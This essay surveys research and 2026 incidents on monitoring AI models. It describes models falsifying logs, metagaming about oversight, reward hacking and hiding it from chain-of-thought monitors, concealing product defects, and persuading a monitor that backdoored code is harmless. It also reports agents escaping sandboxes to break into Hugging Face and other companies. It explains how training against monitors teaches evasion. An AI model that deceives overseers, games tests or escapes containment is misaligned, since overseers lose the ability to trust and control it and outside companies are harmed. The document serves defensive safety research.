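OpenAI's o3 shows how hard it can be to tell where a commercial model's good behaviour comes from. One test, Log Falsification, gives the model a goal and an opportunity to alter records that show it exceeded a limit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3's capability training, which was followed by further training, including alignment training, before release. Between the end of the capability training they studied and the model's release, misaligned actions on the test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model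 had learned to behave honestly for the intended reasons or was still reasoning about oversight without writing it down.

The difference could matter a great deal once a model is deployed. A model that is honest only because it expects to be checked might behave differently for a customer with strict privacy rules if it concluded that nobody was keeping logs.

The effect of the later training varied between tests. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

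Metagaming also occurs outside tests, but it appears to be rare. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of the model's ChatGPT replies. These figures include only the metagaming that models wrote down.

Telling a model that someone is watching may change little. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a user who is usually right believes that answer. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning 20.7% of the time when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, and 21.8% of the time when it said that somebody was monitoring and logging their reasoning. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$).

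The average includes both increases and decreases. After the announcement, Claude Opus 4 mentioned hints 15% of the time, up from 7%, while Kimi K2 Thinking mentioned them slightly less often. Mehta also tried stronger wording, including a warning that hidden influences would be flagged. The rate was 6.3 percentage points higher with the strongest version than with the basic announcement, but with about 220 trials for each wording, this difference could also be due to chance.

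Mehta's experiment measured whether models mentioned a hint, not whether they misbehaved. A program detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", but no person checked the results, and the models did not all answer the same questions in each condition. The result does not contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V3 responded more safely when the prompt announced a safety evaluation. A model may refuse a harmful request because it detects a test and still not mention a hint. Developers therefore can't show that a model's behaviour is independent of oversight in general by testing one kind of announcement on one kind of task.

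Metagaming can be hard to spot in a model's reasoning. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers found these uses only by reading a great deal of text. They also warn that penalising metagaming could teach a model to hide it. For now, they are using the metagaming that models still write down to test other detection methods.

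## Whether to train on a monitor or keep it for checking

The caution about penalising metagaming is part of a wider dispute over whether developers should train on what a monitor detects or use the monitor only for checking.

### The case for keeping monitors out of training

The case against training on a monitor has three premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the first in 2022, and the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him. Training against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but it also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Both avoid the penalty, so training reinforces both.

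The second premise is that hidden misbehaviour is worse than the visible misbehaviour it replaces. Engineers can respond to a model's cheating by repairing the grader, retraining the model or deciding not to release it, but only if they know the model is cheating.

The third premise is that the monitor then loses its value as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to be bad as good, and a monitor passes 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones. A pass raises the chance that the model is good to about 90%. If training teaches bad models to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 51%.

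Experiments support the first premise, since penalties have produced both honest models and evasive ones, but the premise doesn't establish how often each occurs. Whether the second holds depends on how much cheating remains after training. A few hidden cheats may do less harm than many visible ones, especially if nobody would have acted on the visible ones. The third holds even when training has worked, because the developer still can't tell this from the monitor.

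People who accept this argument disagree about what developers can safely train on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He would let developers train on a model's final output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools that reveal this. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also objects to training on judgements of the output, because this too rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

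OpenAI trains its models on judgements of their outputs but tries to keep their reasoning hidden from the graders. In *deliberative alignment*, its method for teaching models safety rules, the judge does not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. But an earlier stage shapes the reasoning by training the model to imitate texts in which a copy of it works through the rules. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the metagaming study, complains that OpenAI uses this method without having shown that it avoids obfuscation.

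### The case for training on some of them

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study by Wong and colleagues, defends research on the forbidden technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want. Developers already train on judges' opinions of outputs, and he sees no principled reason to allow that but forbid training on activations. Some things developers care about may also be easier to specify through activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

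The charge of inconsistency applies to Mowshowitz and OpenAI but not to Wentworth, who rejects all such proxies. He proposes instead to understand a network's concepts well enough to write the right goal into it directly, which nobody can yet do.

Schoen replies to Nanda that the order of causes matters, because activations produce the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the output. Developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on the activations, they have no earlier stage to check. Nanda responds that interpretability includes many techniques. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one may still work, and so may a probe for a different concept.

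He is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining during the run, because the model might stop representing the behaviour in any form a probe can detect. The experiments in Zurich and Tübingen did not show this, but they put little pressure on the model to hide anything.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than Nanda and tentatively recommends training on some monitors, perhaps many, if they are strong and varied. Part of its evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. When the model faced only a monitor that read the code, it used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When it faced only one that read both the code and the reasoning, it used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When it faced both monitors, reasoning no longer helped it get backdoors past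 them.

This suggests that two monitors together can be much harder to evade than either alone. This model did not learn to evade both in this training, but a more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, might.

The essay also proposes a gentler alternative to penalising the model when a judge finds misbehaviour. The judge could describe the general fault, and developers could then train the model on a principle that rules it out. This would give the model less information about exactly what the judge notices. The proposal is plausible, but the essay cites no experiment comparing it with a penalty.

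One commenter objects that without a check held out of training, developers can't know whether training on many monitors produced good behaviour or several kinds of concealment. The essay's author replies that developers can also reason about which outcome a given method makes more likely. They can, but intuitions about training runs are often wrong, as the author concedes, and Wong and colleagues were themselves misled by their first results on probes.

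### When pressure on reasoning conflicts with the task

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether pressure on a model's reasoning will make it less informative. They split the reward into two terms,

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z),$$

where $o$ is the final output and $z$ is the text of the chain of thought. The output term rewards whatever computation leads to a high-scoring answer, while the other term rewards only the wording of the reasoning. The prediction depends on whether one piece of text can satisfy the second term and still describe the computation that the first term requires.

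| Relation between the terms | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict: high-scoring text cannot describe the computation | A penalty for writing about a hack that still earns reward | Falls |
| Orthogonal: some text can do both | A reward for reasoning in capital letters | No change |
| Aligned: high-scoring text leads to better computation | A reward for sound steps in a derivation | Rises |

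The researchers tested this on two tasks, inserting backdoors in code and tracking a series of coin flips. In the second task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence. Monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. This is good evidence that some pressure on reasoning does not harm monitorability, but weaker evidence that aligned pressure improves it. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation.

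On this account, the same monitor can be safe in one environment and harmful in another. A penalty for planning to cheat conflicts with the task only where cheating earns more reward, so engineers who close the loophole also remove the conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, had suggested a simpler rule, that developers may reward the process or the outcome but should not mix the two. The DeepMind account allows developers to reward both when the two rewards don't conflict.

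To classify an environment, though, developers have to know which strategies earn reward in it. They don't know this when the environment has a loophole they haven't found, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

The account also leaves out some losses of monitorability. In their information-theoretic study, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Even though training did not reward or penalise the reasoning itself, the model learned to write convincing working and then exploit the flaw, and a monitor of its reasoning became much less accurate. The DeepMind account mainly concerns tasks where the model needs its written reasoning to get the answer. A model can give a negative number without any reasoning, so this result does not refute the account.

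### Training a model to be easier to monitor

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried this without a monitor or any labelled examples of misbehaviour. They rewarded a model for reasoning that helps to predict its own output. For each task $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z$ and output $o$, and pair $i$ earns

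$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right].$$

The first term measures how likely the output is after the model's own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is on average across all the reasoning in the group. Dividing by the output's length, $|o_i|$, avoids rewarding outputs for being long. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the group's three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.3, so the bracket equals $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If all four pieces were the same boilerplate, the bracket would be zero. On average, the bracket estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output given the prompt, which is how much better a reader can predict the output from the prompt and the reasoning than from the prompt alone.

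The researchers compared two objectives. The first maximises this reward with an emphasis on the least informative reasoning, by ignoring differences among the top quarter of attempts. A model could satisfy it with a private code, for example by writing "blue" before every hack and "green" before every honest solution, which would mean nothing to an outside monitor. The full method therefore adds a constraint,

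$$D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in the outputs it produces after the same reasoning. The starting model would not respond to "blue" with a hack, so giving the word that meaning would be costly.

The researchers began with a small model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed those tests but failed the full set.

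| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Recall on hacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| First objective, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The first objective gave the highest recall but a much less useful monitor. Across its three runs combined, only 23% of the flagged solutions were hacks, compared with 77% in the five runs of the full method. It also replaced many hacks with ordinary wrong answers. But it left fewer hacks undetected, about 5% of all attempts, compared with 17% under the full method and 85% before recovery.

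Under the full method, the hacks that the monitor caught rose from about 1% of all attempts to almost 10%. The disappearance of the best-hidden hacks could have raised recall but not that share, so some hacking must have become easier to see. Anwar and colleagues call this *revelation*, in which the model keeps its strategy and exposes it. They distinguish it from *replacement*, in which the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour.

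To locate the replacement, they had each model write code from the other's reasoning. The original hacking model solved 47.6% of the problems when it continued from the recovered model's reasoning, while the recovered model solved only 10.8% when it continued from the hacking model's. Training had therefore mainly changed the reasoning the model wrote before the code. This is encouraging for monitors because the reasoning strongly influenced the result.

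The full method also helped where the damage had other causes. In one experiment, a customer-service model had learned from documents describing a company's policies to conceal product defects and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. Recovery training cut its false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5% before the training. With models that nobody had deliberately damaged, activation probes and monitors that read the reasoning both became better at predicting unsafe answers on all three safety benchmarks.

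Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, aimed at something narrower. They wanted a model to say in its reasoning when something added to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive, influenced what it did. They tried three methods. In the first, a copy of the model with extra guidance wrote examples for the model to imitate. In the second, the copy scored each word of the model's own reasoning. The third used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

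| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the answer the prompt pushes for | +4 | −2 |
| Model gives another answer | −2 | 0 |

This reward gives 4 points to a model that lies under pressure and admits it in its reasoning, but nothing to one that resists the pressure. Developers who used it on dangerous behaviour could end up teaching the behaviour along with the disclosure.

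It is also hard to measure whether a monitor detects an influence, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Let $p_1$ be how often the target answer occurs with the added text, $p_0$ how often it occurs without, and $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$. If a monitor reports an influence in a share $T$ of the target answers, then its recall on answers that the text really caused lies between

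$$\max\left\{0, \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right\} \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left\{1, \frac{T}{R}\right\}.$$

If the text raises the target answer from 20% to 50% of attempts and the monitor reports an influence in half of that 50%, its true recall could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Fu and colleagues therefore calculated two scores, one from each bound. Across three models, three monitors and three training methods, the upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower-bound score rose in 26. Both bounds could rise even if true recall did not, so this result does not prove that the monitors detect more real influences.

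### Models trained to report on themselves

Another approach is to train the model to act as its own monitor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an *observer*, a role that the researchers added to Qwen3.6-27B alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer answers questions about what the assistant has done or would do. The researchers reward it only for accuracy, which they check against the assistant's actual behaviour. Because the two roles share weights, the observer has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers.

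The researchers tested the observer on problems such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript and 0.776 for asking the assistant itself. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps.

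Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other monitors to read, on average. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.892 after this training. But most methods got worse on two of the tests, including the reward hacking test, which had only 40 cases. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have behaved more obviously, picked up the observer's habit of accurate reporting, or developed activations that are easier to decode. Only the first of these would help the outside monitor, which improved from 0.828 to 0.848. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from what the model reports about itself, which it could stop reporting if it had something to hide.

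### Whether the gains would survive new pressure

None of these studies finished training a model to be monitorable before penalising it for what a monitor found. The nearest evidence is from the earlier experiments in which Anwar and colleagues applied the mutual-information reward and a monitor's penalty at the same time. On programming problems, a model that faced only the penalty hacked less for about 400 updates, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to hacking. A model that also received the reward stopped hacking, and the monitor stayed accurate. On the mathematics task, hacking never took hold. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the reward reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the monitor did not stay as accurate.

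In those runs, the protective reward never stopped. Once that reward stops, later updates do nothing to maintain the link between reasoning and output, and the small programming model had already lost that link once under a monitor's penalty. A direct test would train a recovered model and an ordinary one under the same penalty and count how many updates each takes to evade the monitor. If the recovered model took no more updates than the ordinary one, developers would have to keep the reward active throughout training or repeat the recovery stage at the end.

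Training for monitorability also risks making a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning. Adjusted for length, the compliance rate of a model with shortened reasoning was about 6% before recovery training and 6–7% afterwards. That is reassuring, but following an explicit instruction may not take the same skill as evading a monitor.

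### Dividing monitors between training and checking

Developers with several monitors can train on some and hold back the rest for checking, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends in most cases. Each monitor they add to training makes it harder for the model to evade all the training monitors at once, but leaves one fewer for checking whether it has learned to do so.

The value of a held-out monitor depends on how often it catches what the training monitors miss. Suppose it catches 80% of all misbehaviour but only 30% of the cases that get past the training monitors. After training, most of the remaining misbehaviour will be cases the training monitors miss, so the held-out monitor will catch closer to 30% of it. Developers can estimate this figure in advance by running all their monitors on the same labelled cases. The estimate may be too high, because judges that played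 no part in training also lost accuracy in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

Schoen's ordering suggests that developers could train on outputs and keep the reasoning and activations for checking. A self-reporting observer might also be kept for checking. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. But an observer that shares the assistant's weights might acquire the assistant's faults even if it isn't used to train the assistant.

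Checks also become less reliable with repeated use. If a test passes 10% of bad models and a developer tries ten independent bad versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggests borrowing a correction from statistics and testing a model more strictly the more versions came before it. In this example, the test could pass only 1% of bad models if the overall chance is to stay at about 10%.

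Developers also need to decide in advance what they will do when a held-out monitor finds something. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* largely accepts training away careless work and reward hacking, but says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming (secretly working against them). If developers penalise the model for anything the monitor flagged, that monitor becomes part of training and they need a new one for the next check.

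## How much to intervene: weighing benefit against cost

After developers decide which monitors to act on, they must decide how readily to act. Intervening can prevent harm during training, such as an attack on someone else's computers, and stop a bad habit from earning reward and spreading. But each intervention takes staff time or compute, and halting a run delays everything that depends on it. If the flag was wrong, the model may lose reward for good work or never explore a useful strategy. Even a correct intervention can deprive developers of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that blocking a model's actions limits what developers can learn about how it would act without safeguards.

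### A rule for acting on a flag

Let $p$ be the chance that a flag is right, $L$ the loss that developers avoid by acting on a correct flag, $H$ the harm they do by acting on a false one, and $C$ the cost of acting, which they pay either way. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pL > (1-p)H + C.$$

The value of $p$ depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a share $b$ of rollouts is bad, and the monitor has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

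$$p = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

If 1% of 100,000 rollouts are bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 bad rollouts and 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Developers who act on every flag therefore act 6.5 times for each bad rollout they catch, and 5.5 of those actions are mistakes. Acting is worthwhile only if the loss avoided by catching one bad rollout exceeds 5.5 times the harm of a mistake plus 6.5 times the cost of acting on a flag.

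| Share of rollouts that are bad | Share of flags that are right | Acting pays if $L$ is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | $0.5H + 1.5C$ |
| 1% | 15% | $5.5H + 6.5C$ |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | $55.5H + 56.5C$ |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | $555.5H + 556.5C$ |

When misbehaviour is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad rollouts. If 1% of rollouts are bad, raising recall from 90% to 100% lowers the multiple of $H$ only from 5.5 to 4.95, while halving the false positive rate lowers it to 2.75.

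A second check can do much better than that. Suppose every flag goes to another monitor with the same error rates, and developers act only if both agree. If the two monitors' errors are independent, 77% of the remaining flags are right at a 1% rate of misbehaviour, and acting is worthwhile once $L$ exceeds the cost of acting plus about a third of $H$. However, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second check would help less if the monitors shared blind spots, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments appeared to.

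Developers can also choose an intervention that does little harm when it is wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. In one case, the model had spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its results publicly. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user resumes the session, so the mistake only interrupts the work. The first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI tuned it to do so less.

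### Whether to taper

If an intervention works, misbehaviour becomes rarer, and under the rule there is then less reason to intervene. When the rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the monitor catches 90 bad rollouts per 100,000 instead of 900, but the number of flags drops only from 5,850 to 5,085. At five minutes of human review per flag, the time spent per catch rises from about half an hour to 4.7 hours. Saunders and colleagues ran into the same problem when their Pong learner began to misbehave less often.

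The strongest objection to tapering is that the rarest failures may be the worst. The rule allows for this because $L$ can differ between kinds of misbehaviour. If a failure would do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, and acting has no other downside, it is worth acting on the same monitor as long as the failure occurs in at least about one rollout in 18,000. A developer might therefore stop penalising sloppy comments in code but still halt every apparent attempt to break out of the sandbox. But nobody knows $b$ or $L$ well for a failure that has never happened. OpenAI says in its account of measuring alignment that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation.

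The rule also leaves out how rewarding a hack affects the learner's later behaviour. In *Steering RL Training*, a few early hacks were enough to make hacking common, so $L$ has to include all the later hacks that one rewarded hack would have produced. At the run's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, the example monitor would penalise about 62 honest attempts for every hack it caught. That would seem excessive if each hack mattered only for itself, but preventing the later hacks can justify it. The start of a run, when misbehaviour may be at its rarest, is therefore one of the most valuable times to intervene.

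Late in a run, a falling number of flags is a poor reason to taper oversight, because the learner may be evading the monitor. Even a learner that has improved may relapse, as the one in Pong did. It is safer to taper only the interventions, continue observing, and base the decision to taper on a held-out monitor.

### When to step in

A monitor that waits sees more of an attempt and should judge it better, but has less left to prevent. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models handle this tradeoff. A small student model worked through 1,500 mathematics problems, debugging tasks and brain teasers. Four larger teacher models saw its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

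The teachers interrupted 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, interrupted 98% and 100% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help. When teachers instead saw the whole attempt and were told whether the answer was right, they intervened 54% of the time, close to the student's failure rate of 57%, and chose a point just past the middle.

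The early teachers' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time and did the reverse 5.4% of the time. That is a net gain of 0.20 correct answers per intervention, compared with 0.30 for the informed teachers. Given how often each group intervened, the early teachers added about 18 correct answers per 100 problems and the informed teachers added 16. The informed teachers therefore got roughly 90% of the early teachers' benefit with 60% of the interventions.

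Whether the early teachers intervened too much depends on $C$. The game did not penalize interruptions, and a student that fails 57% of the time usually does need help, so stepping in at once is defensible unless $C$ is more than a fifth of the value of a correct answer. It looks worse if the aim is for the student to learn, because the interventions did not reliably help it with related new problems and the teachers tended to hand over whole solutions. Fifty human teachers, compared on 30 of the brain teasers, intervened less often and later, and were more inclined to give hints.

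The study never updated the student's weights, so it provides evidence about a monitor's judgement but not about how the interruptions would have affected what the student learned. The findings still matter because developers increasingly use language models as monitors, and telling the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary produced similar results. A developer who lets such a model block actions should measure how often it blocks good ones.

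A limit on the number of interventions forces a teacher to be choosier. Torrey and Taylor studied this problem in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), where a trained agent could suggest actions to a learner only a fixed number of times. One way to spend the budget is to advise only in situations where the choice matters, as measured by the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

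The teacher saves its advice when the best action in a situation is worth 10 points and the worst is worth 9, but gives it when the worst would lose 100 points. If the teacher can see which action the learner is about to take, it can save more advice by staying silent when that action is already good. Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. A budget raises $C$ in the rule, because each intervention uses up one that might have done more good later.

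Waiting for a visible mistake is a bad policy if the mistake is already irreversible by then. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses such hazards in simulated robots. One task has two versions that differ in how hard the robot can accelerate. A last-moment correction avoids the barrier in one version but comes too late in the other. The paper's system trains several networks to imitate a person's judgements about danger. Before each action, it simulates the next several steps with a learned model of the environment. If the predicted chance of a catastrophe at any of those steps exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and chooses a safer action.

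In the reported experiments, the learner caused fewer catastrophes and learned faster than with the comparison methods. The system also gives a bonus for exploration but reduces it near predicted danger, so a few hazards don't stop the learner from exploring elsewhere. However, looking further ahead makes the monitor depend on predictions that may be wrong, which can increase false alarms.

### Penalising a rollout or halting the run

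The quantities in the rule differ greatly depending on whether an alert lowers a reward or halts a run. Software can impose thousands of penalties at almost no cost, and one mistaken penalty affects only a small part of an update. But the mistakes add up in the weights, and training on the alerts can make the monitor less useful as a check. A mistaken halt leaves expensive computers idle and takes engineers away from other work, but it doesn't teach the learner anything. If the engineers restart from the saved weights without changing anything, training continues much as it would have.

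Developers can't halt a run every time a monitor with ordinary error rates flags an attempt. With 256 attempts per update and a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single update is over 99.999%. The number of flags is far more informative than any one flag. The monitor would flag about 15 of the 256 attempts if 1% were bad and about 35 if 10% were. The first count would typically vary by only about four by chance, so a jump to 35 would be good reason to halt the run and investigate, even though a third of those flags would be wrong. A single flag can justify a halt only if the harm would be severe or further checks have ruled out most false alarms.

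OpenAI describes a similar practice. During reinforcement learning, it tracks misbehaviour flags across training steps and uses them to investigate and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. Because OpenAI can modify the run in response to these flags, the monitor can still influence training, much as it does when developers repeatedly fix an environment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. This would change the default for an uncertain developer from carrying on to waiting.

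### What monitoring costs OpenAI

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not been running its misbehaviour monitors on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI described its new precautions the following month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

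Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute models use to generate text and actions. The figure varies between workloads. Total training compute rises by a smaller percentage, because a run also uses compute to update the weights. If generating rollouts took half of a run's compute, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

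OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes sense when a pause means some idle time and a real breach could harm outsiders. It would make much less sense for routine reward hacking, where most alarms might be false and a missed case does limited damage.

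Delay may have been a bigger burden than the compute required. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new security standards also took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research. Mia Glaese, the company's head of research according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, said OpenAI was committed to higher standards even when they affected the pace of its work.

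By late October, OpenAI was describing a system that starts with checks that need little compute and uses more on suspicious cases. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen most activity and err on the side of false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. Diario TI reports that in sensitive cases, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Frontier training runs go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn. Because a single turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

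Figures from an earlier OpenAI monitor show why so much filtering is necessary. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of internal coding sessions, many of them caused by deliberate testing. If those numbers are right, the monitor alerted people to fewer than one session in 10,000. With a 5% false positive rate, it would have produced half a million false alarms for every ten million sessions.

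OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. If the probes missed 100 cases of the same misbehaviour, and the reviewer recognised every case it saw, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. It would have only a 5% chance of including a failure that happened once. Random sampling can therefore reveal repeated misbehaviour that a monitor misses while adding only a small share of the activity to the review, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

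To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. Detecting a known incident in a replay is also easier than detecting a new one, and the replay measures only when the alert would have arrived.

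### An alert without a stop

On September 20, a research model in training got past the network filters and contacted a public chatbot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

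So nearly 90% of the time between the breach and the stop came after a person had acknowledged the alert. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. In the rule, $L$ is the loss that acting would avoid, and it shrinks with every minute between a correct flag and a working stop.

OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. By November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff spend deciding whether to give the order.

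OpenAI also reduced the harm that a missed or late alert could do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that the company relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet be sure of a model's alignment. The company acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to search for ways out of the new environment, which also uses substantial compute.

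### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause and saw no need for one, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The Anthropic numbers most useful for the rule come from evaluations, not training. Tom's Hardware reports that the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude had internet access and found three in which it had hacked real companies. Google has confirmed that its Gemini models also hacked three companies, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of runs.

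Anthropic found one incident in 47,002 runs, though its search may have missed others. At that rate, the monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 2,600 false alarms for each real incident it caught. Developers would not accept that ratio if each false alarm halted a training run, but they might if it only paused a test for a few minutes, since a break-in at another company could do far more than 2,600 times as much harm as such a pause.

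This failure also had a remedy that took less work. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Checking the network settings before the tests would have prevented the break-ins without anyone reviewing flags.
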